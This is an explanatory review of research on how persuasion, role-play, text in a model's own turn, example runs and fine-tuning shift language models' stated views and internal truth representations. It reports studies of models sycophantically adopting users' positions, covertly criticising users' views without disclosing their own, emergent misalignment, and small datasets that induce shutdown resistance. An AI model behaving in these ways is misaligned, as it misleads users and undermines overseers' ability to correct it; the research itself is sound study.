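Models changed their answers more when another model argued with them than when they only read documents. Geng and colleagues tested this with 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raise safety concerns, choosing cases on which the models disagreed. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers after ten rounds of debate and 72.7% after one-sided persuasion with facts and data. Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9% and 27.2%. The gap between debate and reading is hard to interpret because the reading tests used different questions, and because a "changed belief" on the safety requests may just mean that the model became more willing to comply.

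The persuader used one of five techniques: information, values, social norms, empathy or the endorsement of respected figures. GPT-5 changed between 60.8% and 72.7% of its answers depending on the technique, and GPT-OSS between 22.8% and 24.4%. An appeal to empathy differs from a list of facts in content as well as tone, so these results don't isolate the effect of voice either.

Newer studies also find large shifts in models' stated views during conversation. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), used simulated users to press ten models over five turns. The model kept the same position throughout in only 31.5% of conversations. When the user took a side, the model moved from a different position to agreeing with the user in 44.0% of conversations. In many of these, the model had started by refusing to hold any opinion,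 so it was not talked out of an earlier one.

A model's response may depend more on who is arguing than on how they argue. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reports that models were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones. Receptiveness also varied with a user's apparent competence and, less strongly and consistently, with rhetorical strategy. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) includes a preliminary test of six recent models in Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify hidden enemies. The models became more suspicious of a player when a trusted speaker made the accusation, and less suspicious when a distrusted speaker did.

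### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated the book experiment on 2026 models. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment, reported in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, on systems that look up documents before answering. They planted accurate but one-sided documents in a collection and asked 210 contested questions. For each question, the system passed five documents to the model, and a judge model scored the answer 1 for support, 0 for neutrality and −1 for opposition.

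When planted documents made up an average of 6.4% of the debate material on a topic, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.115 with supporting documents and −0.129 with opposing ones. At 18.9%, the averages were 0.373 and −0.325. Four other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, also leaned towards the planted side, though Gemma-4-31B moved only slightly with opposing documents.

The models were told to use only the documents, so a one-sided answer may be a faithful report of one-sided sources. The user gets a slanted answer either way, but the experiment can't show whether the model would keep that position after the documents were removed.

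Yang and colleagues then tried two remedies. An instruction to weigh both sides, and not to accept a conclusion because a document was longer or used stronger language, moved the averages 0.019 to 0.130 closer to zero when used alone. Replacing the five documents with a balanced set, without the instruction, moved them 0.186 to 0.287 closer. The mix of positions therefore seems to have mattered more than forceful wording, unless the models were unable to ignore forceful wording when told to. The researchers could have tested this directly, because they had an encyclopaedia-style paraphrase of each of 1,898 documents, but they used the paraphrases only to train the program that detects a document's stance.

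There is better evidence that the effect of conversation is not just noise. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, assigned simulated people a side in a policy dispute and tracked them over repeated rounds. Without discussion, every agent in the five models they tested kept its side for 20 rounds, so the changes that occurred with discussion were not random drift. Once the agents could talk, those running on GPT-4.1 stayed in separate camps, those on Claude Sonnet 5 partly did, and those on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 abandoned their camps. Newer models are evidently not always harder to move. But the researchers had assigned these roles, and a role may be easier to give up than a default opinion.

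### Models with opinions of their own

These findings could mean that a model reflects whatever text it is given. In experiments by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, every model with enough usable answers moved left when a short biography called the user liberal and right when it called the user conservative. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results from six newer models that were asked for help with 220 contested questions.

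The researchers first forced each model to choose a side, in a fresh context. Later they asked it for help on behalf of users who leaned one way or the other, and two judge models scored each reply from −4 to 4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the side the model had chosen. Suppose a model favours cancelling student debt, and its reply scores 3 for a user who agrees and −1 for a user who disagrees. The average, 1, measures how far the model favours its own position across both replies. Half the difference, 2, measures how far it follows the user.

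On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B largely followed the user. Grok 4.6 tended to push its own view, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies. All six pushed their own views much harder on moral questions. Across the models and topics, replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the model had chosen the opposite side and 16% of the time when it had chosen the same side. In 85% of replies that criticised the user's position, the model never said it held a view of its own.

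When forced to choose on policy questions, Muse took a strong position on 73% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 on only 4%. In the book experiment, a forced yes/no answer from a model like Sonnet 5 may therefore be close to a coin toss, in which case a book that flips the answer has changed the model's views very little.

Ministral followed users' political leanings almost perfectly, but a probe of its internal activity could still identify the side it had chosen for itself with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. That signal can also affect replies. When Pradhan and colleagues pushed Qwen's internal activity against its own side, its average score on hypothetical questions fell from 1.29 to −1.76. The same push made almost no difference when Qwen was told to argue an assigned side. Pradhan and colleagues define a model's position by its forced choices and do not call it a belief. The probe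 may also be picking up something more general about the model's usual character.

Even so, a model can follow someone else's view in its answer while a trace of its own view remains in its internal state. Grok 4's conservative answers after reading Kirk could be an example. Pradhan and colleagues gave their models one stated leaning and no book, so it would be useful to run such a probe on an open-weight model before and after it reads a book.

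## Does speaking for a view make a model treat it as true?

A model that has just argued for a view tends to favour it in later answers, even when told to ignore what it wrote. The experiment with political books could not separate the effect of writing from that of reading. The difference matters to anyone who uses a model as a ghostwriter. Suppose the makers of Noctavine ask a model for a cheerful post about their powder, and minutes later a colleague asks in the same chat whether the powder works. Everyone knew that the post did not express the model's own view, but it is still in the context, marked as something the model said.

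### Essays for and against Putin

In a procedure called induced compliance, a psychologist nudges someone into arguing for a position they reject and then asks what they think. Many people move towards the position, particularly if they believe they chose to argue for it. Someone whose employer demanded the argument can attribute it to that demand. One leading explanation for this shift is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own opinion, which a person can relieve by changing the opinion. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) gives the related example of a smoker who hears the evidence against smoking and, instead of stopping, finds fault with it or remembers a 90-year-old grandmother who smokes.

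Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried the procedure on OpenAI's GPT-4o in October 2024. They told the model that they were preparing material for a future study and wanted an essay of about 600 words on whether Vladimir Putin is a good or a bad leader. They said it could "freely choose" which side to argue, but that they already had some essays for one side and needed more for the other. In the control chats, GPT-4o wrote about the normal distribution, or bell curve.

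The researchers then announced an unrelated task, asking GPT-4o to rate Putin from 1 to 7 on his leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. They told it not to base its answers on the essay and to give its "true perceptions". They asked each question in a separate branch of the chat so that one rating could not influence the next. GPT-4o's ratings differed between days and between accounts, so the researchers always ran all three kinds of chat on the same day and in the same account.

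Study 1 had 150 chats, 50 for each kind of essay. Its results are in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. Compared with the control essay, a positive essay raised the ratings by a *d* of 2.16 and a negative one lowered them by 1.80. Lehr and colleagues point out that these effects are large by the standards of human experiments, but the comparison is a little unfair. The spread here is small because the scores come from one model answering the same question many times rather than from different people, and a small spread makes *d* large.

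In a pilot study, GPT-4o was ordered to write the essays and rated Putin's overall leadership at 3.98 on average after the control essay, 5.24 after a positive essay and 2.88 after a negative one. The rise of 1.26 points (*d* = 2.65) took the rating from "neither good nor bad" to "slightly good". Even a shift of that size is surprising, given how often Putin must appear in the model's training data, but the pilot did not yet include the instruction to ignore the essay.

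Study 2 repeated the experiment with 900 chats and varied whether the prompt seemed to offer a choice. Half of the prompts kept the polite wording, and the other half gave an order ("I insist you write a positive essay about Putin"). Relative to control, the positive essay had an effect size (*d*) of 2.75 with choice and 2.01 under orders. For the negative essay, the effect sizes were 1.83 with choice and 1.37 under orders.

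### Does the choice effect require a self?

Lehr and colleagues considered a simpler explanation for the result of Study 1, a "context window effect" in which praise for Putin in the context makes more praise likely. They argue that such an effect should not depend on whether the model chose its side. Because the shift was larger when the model had a choice, they conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of the human sense of self, but they deny that the result is evidence of consciousness.

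Most of the shift did not depend on choice, however. The gap between ratings after positive and negative essays was 2.32 standard deviations when the model had a choice and 1.76, about three quarters as large, when it did not. Human experiments typically find little change when people have no choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that a second process, such as the context window effect, may contribute to the shift alongside whatever produces the extra quarter.

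Even the extra quarter may be explainable without assuming that the model has a self. The prompts differ in more than whether they offer a choice, since the polite one describes both kinds of essay up to its last sentence, while the order names one side and repeats the demand. A text predictor would also have a good reason to respond to choice. In human writing, people who volunteer an opinion usually go on expressing it, whereas people who wrote under orders often don't, so a freely chosen essay is better evidence about its author. Self-perception theory, which Lehr and colleagues discuss, similarly proposes that people work out their attitudes partly by looking at what they have done. A model that infers its character from the transcript could do the same without having any discomfort to relieve.

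Sycophancy is a less likely explanation of the choice effect. "I insist" expresses a stronger wish than "we need more of these", so a model that was adapting to the user's apparent opinion should have shifted more when it was ordered to write the essay than when it was given a choice. Differences in essay quality don't seem to explain the effect either. Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 Putin essays for positivity, clarity and similar qualities, and adjusting for these ratings reduced the choice effect only from 0.56 to 0.53 standard deviations. Claude consistently refused to call the pro-Putin essays persuasive, so they instead asked it how satisfying each essay would be to a reader who already agreed with it.

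The choice effect is also less stable than the basic shift. In Study 2 it was much larger for positive essays (a *d* of 0.98 between the choice and order conditions) than for negative ones (0.25), which Lehr and colleagues attribute to a small general tendency for choice to raise ratings. In the leadership pilot, whose prompts were less closely matched, choice strengthened the effect of the negative essays but not the positive ones. Most of their twelve pilots supported the main result, but a few, mainly those with weaker versions of the prompt, did not clearly support it.

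### Reading the essay instead of writing it

In both main studies, GPT-4o wrote every essay it had in context, so neither study can show that writing an essay, rather than just reading one, caused the shift.

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated Study 1 three times and added conditions, half of the total, in which the user supplied the essay. One repeat used the ChatGPT website and another used OpenAI's programming interface. In the third, the researchers put the whole exchange into a single message, with labels showing who had written what. The ratings followed the essay's direction in every condition, including those in which the model had not written the essay.

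So exposure is enough to move the ratings. This rules out dissonance as a necessary cause, since a model that only receives an essay has no behaviour of its own to justify. Authorship may still affect the size of the shift. Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the choice experiment. They argue that models respond to many arbitrary changes of wording, and that Study 2 does not distinguish the effect of choice from the effects of those changes.

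In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answered that they had only ever described the model as mimicking human dissonance. They also presented new data that, in their view, invalidate the evidence against them.

The context usually includes signs of who is speaking, and models respond to them. Cummins and colleagues therefore overstate one part of their critique when they argue that a model does not meaningfully distinguish text it generated from text a user provided, because everything ends up in the same context. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models received the same counterargument to an answer, either anonymously or with a clause attributing it to their own earlier output. They changed their answers more often when the argument was supposedly their own, by 7.1 percentage points on average. The difference was positive in every model, though tiny in some (0.5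 points in Llama-3.1-8B).

Presenting an answer as the model's own can also make the model less likely to change it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that models tend to keep their earlier answer if they can see it. This tendency nearly disappeared when the researchers told the models that the same answer came from another model of similar size. Models kept their answers in this study and changed them in the other, but in both, words influenced them more when the context presented those words as their own.

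A single word is enough for a measurable effect. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, placed a "Yes" or "No" in a model's own turn, for example in reply to "Is chess a sport?", and then asked something else about the same thing, such as whether chess is physically demanding. The effect, which Armstrong calls coupling, is

κ = ℓ(second answer | first was Yes) − ℓ(second answer | first was No),

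where ℓ is the logarithm of the odds that the model says yes. The two conversations differ in exactly one word, so any difference between the second answers must come from it. The experiment covered 22 open models and 3,600 pairs of questions. In every model, most of the coupling ran through a single direction in the model's internal activity, and removing that direction left at most 17% of it.

Some of this is ordinary inference, since a speaker who calls chess a sport probably thinks it takes some effort. But a one-word answer contains no argument and almost no style, so a model's earlier speech can influence its later answers without relying on either. Armstrong always put the first answer in the model's turn, never the user's, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the effect came from the answer being the model's own.

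### A truth probe that survives "opposite day"

A model's rating of Putin is only a stated belief. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) also looked at models' internal activity in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mostly using Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

The researchers started with yes/no questions about basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and chose them so that "yes" was correct for about half. They ran each question through Gemma twice, once with "Yes" as the reply and once with "No", and recorded the model's internal activity at that word. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for sorting cases into two groups, to separate the activity for true replies from that for false ones. The resulting probe scores any reply as more or less factual.

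Such a probe might detect something other than truth. Developers train models to answer factually, so the true answer is nearly always the expected one too. To separate the two, Lampinen and colleagues told Gemma in a short exchange that it was opposite day, a children's game, and gave two sample answers, one of which was that every Fortune 500 company is in Antarctica. The probe's scores reversed, so false replies now scored as factual. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on ordinary and opposite-day questions together, labelling each reply by the real facts. To succeed, the new probe had to find a signal that tracked the facts even when the expected answer changed. They used it in all the later experiments.

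They summarised the probe's scores in a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(*q*, *a*⁺) − φ(*q*, *a*⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score for a reply, *a*⁺ is the factual reply to question *q*, *a*⁻ is the false one, and the sum runs over the questions. As an invented example, if the probe gives the factual reply 2.1 and the false one −1.4, the question adds 3.5 to the margin. If the scores later become −0.8 and 1.2, it subtracts 2.0. A negative total means that the probe scores false replies higher than factual ones on average.

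### Two conversations with Gemma

Lampinen and colleagues then gave Gemma two long conversations as context. In one, taken from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras, which some Indian traditions hold to be centres of energy in the body, and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had produced neither conversation, but the researchers replayed them as if it had, changing the model's name where necessary, and tested Gemma at different points in each.

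| Gemma's correct answers (%) | No earlier conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| What kind of system it is | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

Because the questions were balanced, a model that guessed or always said yes would score about 50%. Gemma's score of 0% on chakras means that it was systematically answering from the opposing view. The probe results matched these answers. The margin became negative on the topic of each conversation but stayed roughly the same on general facts. The middle rows show that after a conversation in which "it" had claimed to be a god, Gemma also did much worse on questions such as whether it is a large language model.

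The chakra result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result, because the right answers about a model's consciousness are open to dispute. Lampinen and colleagues had to choose one side to treat as factual, and they chose denials of subjective experience.

Replaying a script worked about as well as a real conversation. When the researchers held the consciousness conversation live with Gemma, repeating the user's side as closely as its replies allowed, the probe's scores reversed in a similar way. Whether Gemma composed the words itself therefore seems to matter little. This fits the finding of Cummins and colleagues that a supplied essay also moves ratings. It is also compatible with the studies in which ownership mattered, because the replayed lines still appeared in Gemma's own turns. A model's only record of what it wrote is its context, so if a developer pastes another model's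 notes into an agent's side of the conversation, the agent may well treat them as its own.

The reversals were also quick to undo. Lampinen and colleagues used a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, one for and one against. After a few turns, the probe's scores swung with each change of speaker. If the arguments had gradually persuaded Gemma, its scores should have settled or drifted instead, since both sides' arguments remained in the context throughout. The swing was smaller when the researchers added one exchange to the chakra conversation, in which the user reveals that this was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin moved considerably back towards the facts but did not become positive again.

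Stories had much less effect. The user asked for a science-fiction story, and the model's turn contained one about either a civilisation inside the sun or a conscious language model that shared Gemma's name. The sun story barely changed the scores for questions on its subject. The language-model story changed the scores on its subject somewhat more, but far less than the conversations had. Both stories were in the model's own turn, as in the chakra script, but the narrator of a story about people living in the sun is clearly not the Assistant reporting facts. Subject and length also differed, so this is not a controlled comparison of fiction and sincere speech, but it suggests that having "written" a text matters less than having spoken in it as oneself.

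Lampinen and colleagues conclude that Gemma's internal activity reorganises to suit the role it is playing, and they favour this explanation over a change in its beliefs. Under either explanation, someone who asks a mystical chatbot whether to replace a prescription with chakra work could get harmful advice. But the distinction affects the remedy, because one critical exchange can partly reverse a role and a new chat should remove it.

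The study used few conversations, and the two main ones are extreme. The effect also seems to depend on model size. Reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion version. In Qwen3 14B, another company's model, the researchers could repeat only the opposite-day test, because the model answered the consciousness questions at chance even with an empty context. They also read the probe after the reply was already present, so the scores may result from the answer rather than cause it. In a separate test, they pushed Gemma's activity along a direction that normally makes it say yes. The push made it say no after the chakra conversation but still made it say yes after the consciousness conversation.

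### When the role is an open pretence

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found that models can play a part convincingly with little internal change. In the experiment, Llama 3.3 70B played ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. A system prompt described each character's identity, period, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge, so the experiment did not separate voice from beliefs. The model stayed in character every time it was asked who it was.

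The test used pairs of falsehoods on the same subject. Darwin would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves, as his contemporaries did, but he would have rejected other false statements about light. If playing Darwin changed what the model represents as true, a truth probe should score the aether claim closer to true and the other falsehoods the same as before. The score for the aether claim hardly changed. The prompt did have some effect, since for all fifteen characters the probe scored falsehoods the character believed as less false than matched falsehoods the character would have rejected. But the model's representation of what is true remained largely unchanged.

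Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character improved its acting but did little to make it treat the characters' beliefs as true. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, the characters' false beliefs rose by only 0.05. When a user objected that many experts disagreed, the model defended those beliefs just 14% of the time. A more intensive method trains the model on a written account of the character's voice and worldview, then on the character's own reflections. With this method, the false beliefs rose by 0.12 and the model defended them 62% of the time.

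It is unclear why the probes reversed in Gemma and barely moved in Llama. Sturgeon and colleagues scored bare statements in the user's turn, while Lampinen and colleagues scored replies in the model's turn, where a role should show most, but Sturgeon and colleagues found no significant difference when they placed the statements in the model's turn. The difference may also come from the models or the probes. A more interesting possibility is that the kind of role matters. An instruction to play Darwin makes the pretence explicit, as a story does, whereas in the chakra script the Assistant slides into its claims without anyone saying it is a game. No experiment has yet compared the same claims under an explicit and an unannounced role, though one would not be hard to run.

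### Telling a model what it believes

A model might adopt a belief from a description of its character, without being given a script. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests this with documents about Qwen3, the model's own public identity. The documents say that Qwen3 holds a false belief, such as that lipoic acid is not a cofactor (a helper molecule) for a certain enzyme, and make clear that the belief is false. If the model answers by predicting what Qwen3 would say, it should repeat the mistake, but if it uses everything it knows to help the user, it should answer correctly.

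In the in-context version, the researchers put up to 30,000 tokens of these documents in the first message, along with a trivial question about whether they were all in English. They then asked the model eight questions about what Qwen3 believes and eight about the chemistry itself. The model readily accepted that Qwen3 holds the false belief but did not adopt it. The result was the same whether the system prompt called the model Qwen, called it Claude or told it to role-play Qwen as well as it could.

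Behaviour was easier to change than belief. When the documents described a habit, such as refusing harmless questions about China, the model's own behaviour could shift in context. Documents full of refusals may make refusal seem like the expected response. The evidence doesn't fit the explanation that the model recognised itself in the description, because the system prompts produced similar results and the model showed the habit slightly more when told that it was Claude.

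After fine-tuning on about 20,000 such documents, the model behaved more as if it were role-playing. It now repeated the false belief more often when the system prompt said it was Qwen than when it said Claude, and most often when told to role-play Qwen. This effect was much weaker for beliefs that could hurt someone, such as a mistaken belief about when a toxic gas can form. A model that only predicted Qwen3's errors would repeat them even when they could hurt the user, so the researchers conclude that the model is mostly well described as being the character, with some tendency to predict it from outside.

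The failure in context is weaker evidence than it seems, because the documents gave the right answer along with the mistake, so a model that trusted them fully would still get the chemistry right. The researchers call the set-up "pretty jank", since users rarely send a model a pile of reports about its odd beliefs and then ask about those beliefs. They suggest that safety training may also teach models not to take on strange traits from their context. Still, the result contrasts with the one for Gemma. A third-person report that the model believes something did not produce the belief, while a transcript in which the model itself asserts it produced both the answers and the internal pattern. For the newsletter, the equivalent comparison would be between a note saying "this assistant is a fan of Noctavine" and ten earlier turns in which the assistant recommends it.

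### Where voice comes in

Casting a model as the speaker appears to matter more than exposing it to the same kind of material, although exposure alone can change its ratings, as the supplied Putin essays did. None of this evidence isolates the effect of voice. The Putin experiment held register roughly constant, since the positive and negative essays came from the same request, with the same length and purpose, and differed in the side they took. The ratings moved in opposite directions, so the essay register can't have determined the direction of the change. It may have affected the size, but Lehr and colleagues tried no other register.

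In the chakra conversation, the mystical tone, the claims and the part given to the model all grew stronger together, so any of them could have caused the reversal. The scripted argument about consciousness is a little more helpful, because its two speakers were copies of the same model and presumably sounded much alike, yet the probe's scores changed with each turn. Armstrong's one-word answers had even less of a voice. A change of voice therefore doesn't seem necessary for a role to have an effect.

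Voice could still make it easier for a model to fall into a role, by signaling that another character has replaced the Assistant. The flat rewrite suggested earlier for the newsletter could test this with the chakra script too, keeping the same claims in the same turns but wording them like a clinic leaflet. A weaker reversal after that version would be the first direct sign that the voice itself contributes to the reversal.

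## Can a style or a run of examples bring a whole outlook with it?

A model that repeats a newsletter's opinions may have inferred from the wording what kind of person wrote it, and answered as that person. If so, adopting the newsletter's voice could also lead the model to express opinions that the newsletter never mentions.

### Working out who is speaking

Marks and colleagues credit this idea to several earlier writers and rephrase it as a question about what sort of character would give a particular reply to a particular prompt. They apply it mainly to training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests also began to express a wish to harm people. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task "emergent misalignment". In Marks and colleagues' account, someone who slips security holes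 into a stranger's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like a malicious person.

Training on the same code doesn't make the model broadly misaligned when the prompts openly ask for insecure code, because writing what the user requested isn't a sign of malice. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play. The behaviour looks much the same in both cases, but we would draw different conclusions about the child. The parody note suggested earlier as a test for the newsletter relies on the same logic.

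The contrast isn't always easy to reproduce. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, on insecure code and on similar code presented as teaching material. Between 1.8 and 5.2% of the model's open answers were misaligned after the insecure code, and between 4.5 and 8.0% after the teaching material, the opposite of the expected result. A finer measurement on identical code did find the expected difference, as the first training step moved the model slightly further towards harmful answers when the prompt did not present the code as educational.

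### The arithmetic of a run of examples

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put the inference of a persona into an equation. They start from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability. Let *c* be the hypothesis that the speaker has a certain persona, *c*′ the hypothesis that the speaker does not, and *x* the examples in the context. Then

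p(*c*|*x*) / p(*c*′|*x*) = [p(*c*) / p(*c*′)] × [p(*x*|*c*) / p(*x*|*c*′)].

The left side is the odds of the persona after the examples. The first bracket is the odds before them, and the second is how much better the persona explains the examples than its absence does. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log odds = log [p(*c*) / p(*c*′)] + log [p(*x*|*c*) / p(*x*|*c*′)].

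The first term on the right is a constant, *b*, which is negative for a persona that the model rarely adopts unprompted. For the second term, Bigelow and colleagues assume that all examples inconsistent with a hypothesis count equally against it. All the examples in their persona experiments fit the persona, so the evidence should grow in proportion to *N*, the number of examples.

Real models learn more slowly than that. Earlier measurements suggest that each new example adds less than the one before, and that the *n*th adds an amount proportional to 1/*n*^α. The total over *N* examples is then proportional to *N*^(1−α), which the equation multiplies by a constant, γ, for how informative the examples are.

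The last part of the equation covers steering, in which researchers add a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. Bigelow and colleagues calculated the pattern by comparing the model's average activity on answers that fit the persona with its activity on answers that don't. If the persona corresponds to a single direction in that activity, steering with strength *m* should shift the log odds by *a*·*m*, whatever text the model is reading. The complete model is

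log odds = *a*·*m* + *b* + γ*N*^(1−α),

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−log odds)).

In an invented case without steering, let *m* = 0, *b* = −4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.4.

| Examples (*N*) | Log odds | Probability of answering as the persona |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.00 | 2% |
| 8 | −2.26 | 9% |
| 16 | −1.36 | 20% |
| 32 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 64 | 2.06 | 89% |
| 128 | 5.19 | 99% |

The persona becomes more likely than not when the log odds pass zero. Solving for that point gives

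*N*\* = [−(*a*·*m* + *b*) / γ]^(1/(1−α)),

which here is (4 / 0.5)^(1/0.6), or 32 examples. The first example adds 0.5 to the log odds and the 32nd adds less than 0.08, yet the probability rises fastest around the middle of the table, because a given change in log odds moves a probability most when it is near 50%. A tester who tried eight examples and saw little effect could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model was immune.

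The equation has no term for voice, but voice could affect the result in at least two ways. An unmistakable voice might raise the starting odds. Moving *b* from −4 to −3, for example, would cut the number of examples needed from 32 to about 20. Voice might also make each example stronger evidence, and raising γ from 0.5 to 0.6 would cut the number from 32 to about 24. An experiment could distinguish these effects, since higher starting odds would show up before the model had seen any examples.

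### How well the equation fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with five personas that developers normally train models to avoid, such as a narcissist and someone who believes life has no meaning. For each persona, they had 1,000 statements and asked the model whether it would say each one. Before each new statement, the context held up to 128 earlier questions of this kind, all answered as the persona would answer them.

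The equation's predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98 on data left out of the fitting, averaged over the five personas. For two other models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.97. The data left out were results at particular steering strengths, so the test measured how well the equation fills gaps in a curve already fitted to the same persona. Predicting how many examples a new persona would need is harder. The equation also fails under very strong steering, when the model's answers become close to random.

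Most of the tests used models with 7 to 9 billion weights, which are small by current standards. In the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the fit was again 0.98, but a few examples were enough to bring out the persona. This is only one model, but the result gives no reason to expect larger models to be more resistant.

It is less clear that the equation describes a model inferring who is speaking. The examples were yes/no opinions with almost no style, and each new question came from the same set as the examples. A model that had only learned the rule "agree with the selfish statements" would follow the same curve. Bigelow and colleagues also tried a task with no persona, learning swapped sentiment labels for sentences from financial news, and the equation fitted that nearly as well (0.96), so it may describe how models learn any consistent pattern from examples. Testing whether examples bring a whole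 outlook with them would require examples on one subject and questions on another.

### Old names for birds

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on outdated names for birds, and the models then answered other questions as if they were living in the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues mention an answer that the United States has 38 states, which was last true in 1889. The bird names have nothing to do with American government, but a person who used them in earnest probably lived in the nineteenth century, when that answer could have been correct.

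Of all the results in this area, the one involving old bird names comes closest to showing a choice of words bringing a set of factual claims with it. Two naturalists a century apart could use different names for the same bird, so the old and new names differ more in register than in meaning. An obsolete name is also unusually good evidence of when its user was writing. A warm tone reveals much less about the writer, since wellness copywriters, nurses and estate agents all use one.

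This result came from training, so we can't use it to estimate how far reading a Victorian bird guide during a chat would shift a model's answers, if at all.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, looked for many more cases of this kind by automating the search for small training sets, of about 150 questions and answers each, that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour on other subjects. The eight target behaviours included a nineteenth-century persona, signs of distress, and resistance to being shut down. They used a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and produced 6,575 datasets. One dataset contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

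Most of these effects were not specific to the small model. When Ye and colleagues trained five other models on the datasets, 72% produced the same behaviour in all five. The figure was 85% for the nineteenth-century persona and 55% for a dataset that encouraged drunk driving. But the effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training.

People found the side effects hard to foresee. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read samples from the datasets and guessed which behaviour each would produce. They were right 63% of the time. Random guesses would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets produced several of the behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time, but that figure slightly overstates its skill, since its usual second choice was resistance to shutdown, which two-thirds of the datasets produced.

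These results are hard to explain with a simple version of persona inference. Old bird names suggest a speaker to any reader, but experts could barely identify one in many of these datasets. The models may be responding to clues too faint for people to notice. Alternatively, some side effects may have little to do with a speaker. Ye and colleagues list ordinary learning from data and the geometry of a model's internal activity as rival explanations.

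### How far a trained trait spreads

A persona would bring a whole outlook with it only if it affected the model's answers on every subject. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, or to flatter users on one subject, such as law. They then counted how often the same behaviour appeared on other subjects.

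They converted each rate to a *z*-score, its position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The scores for the two subjects then fell close to a straight line:

*z*(other subject) = intercept + slope × *z*(trained subject).

With an invented intercept of −0.5 and slope of 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice on home repairs 31% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the home-repair rate would rise to 54%.

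For each pair of subjects, models from different companies fell on roughly the same line. Training for longer or at a different speed mostly moved a model along that line, so those settings reduced the spread only by weakening the trained behaviour. Training only the network's last few layers made the line flatter for unsafe advice. The line was also less reliable for models left out of the fitting, particularly for unsafe advice.

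Models trained to flatter users on one subject did so about as often on other subjects, whichever layers the researchers trained. Unsafe advice usually spread less, possibly because flattery is largely a way of treating the user, which fits any topic, while little of what a model learns from bad advice about medicines applies to ladders. If so, a persona's manner may spread more easily than its opinions on particular matters, but this is a guess because the study compared only two traits.

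### Persona and style inside the model

Reading and this training seem to act partly on the same mechanisms inside a model. Marks and colleagues describe work by Chen and colleagues (2025) on "persona vectors", directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Training data can shift a model along these directions, and so can a system prompt or a few examples of the trait in the context. These findings do not show how strongly a short document acts on those mechanisms, or for how long.

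Nadaf's experiment bears on whether this machinery separates a speaker's character from the style of the speech. The Qwen model wrote a response under a neutral prompt, then read it twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. Because the response was identical both times, any difference in the model's activity over those words had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated domains, including code and sport, and extracted the part of the difference common to all four. Nadaf then used the same procedure to extract two more patterns for comparison, one from contrasts of style, such as formal against casual, and one from contrasts of topic.

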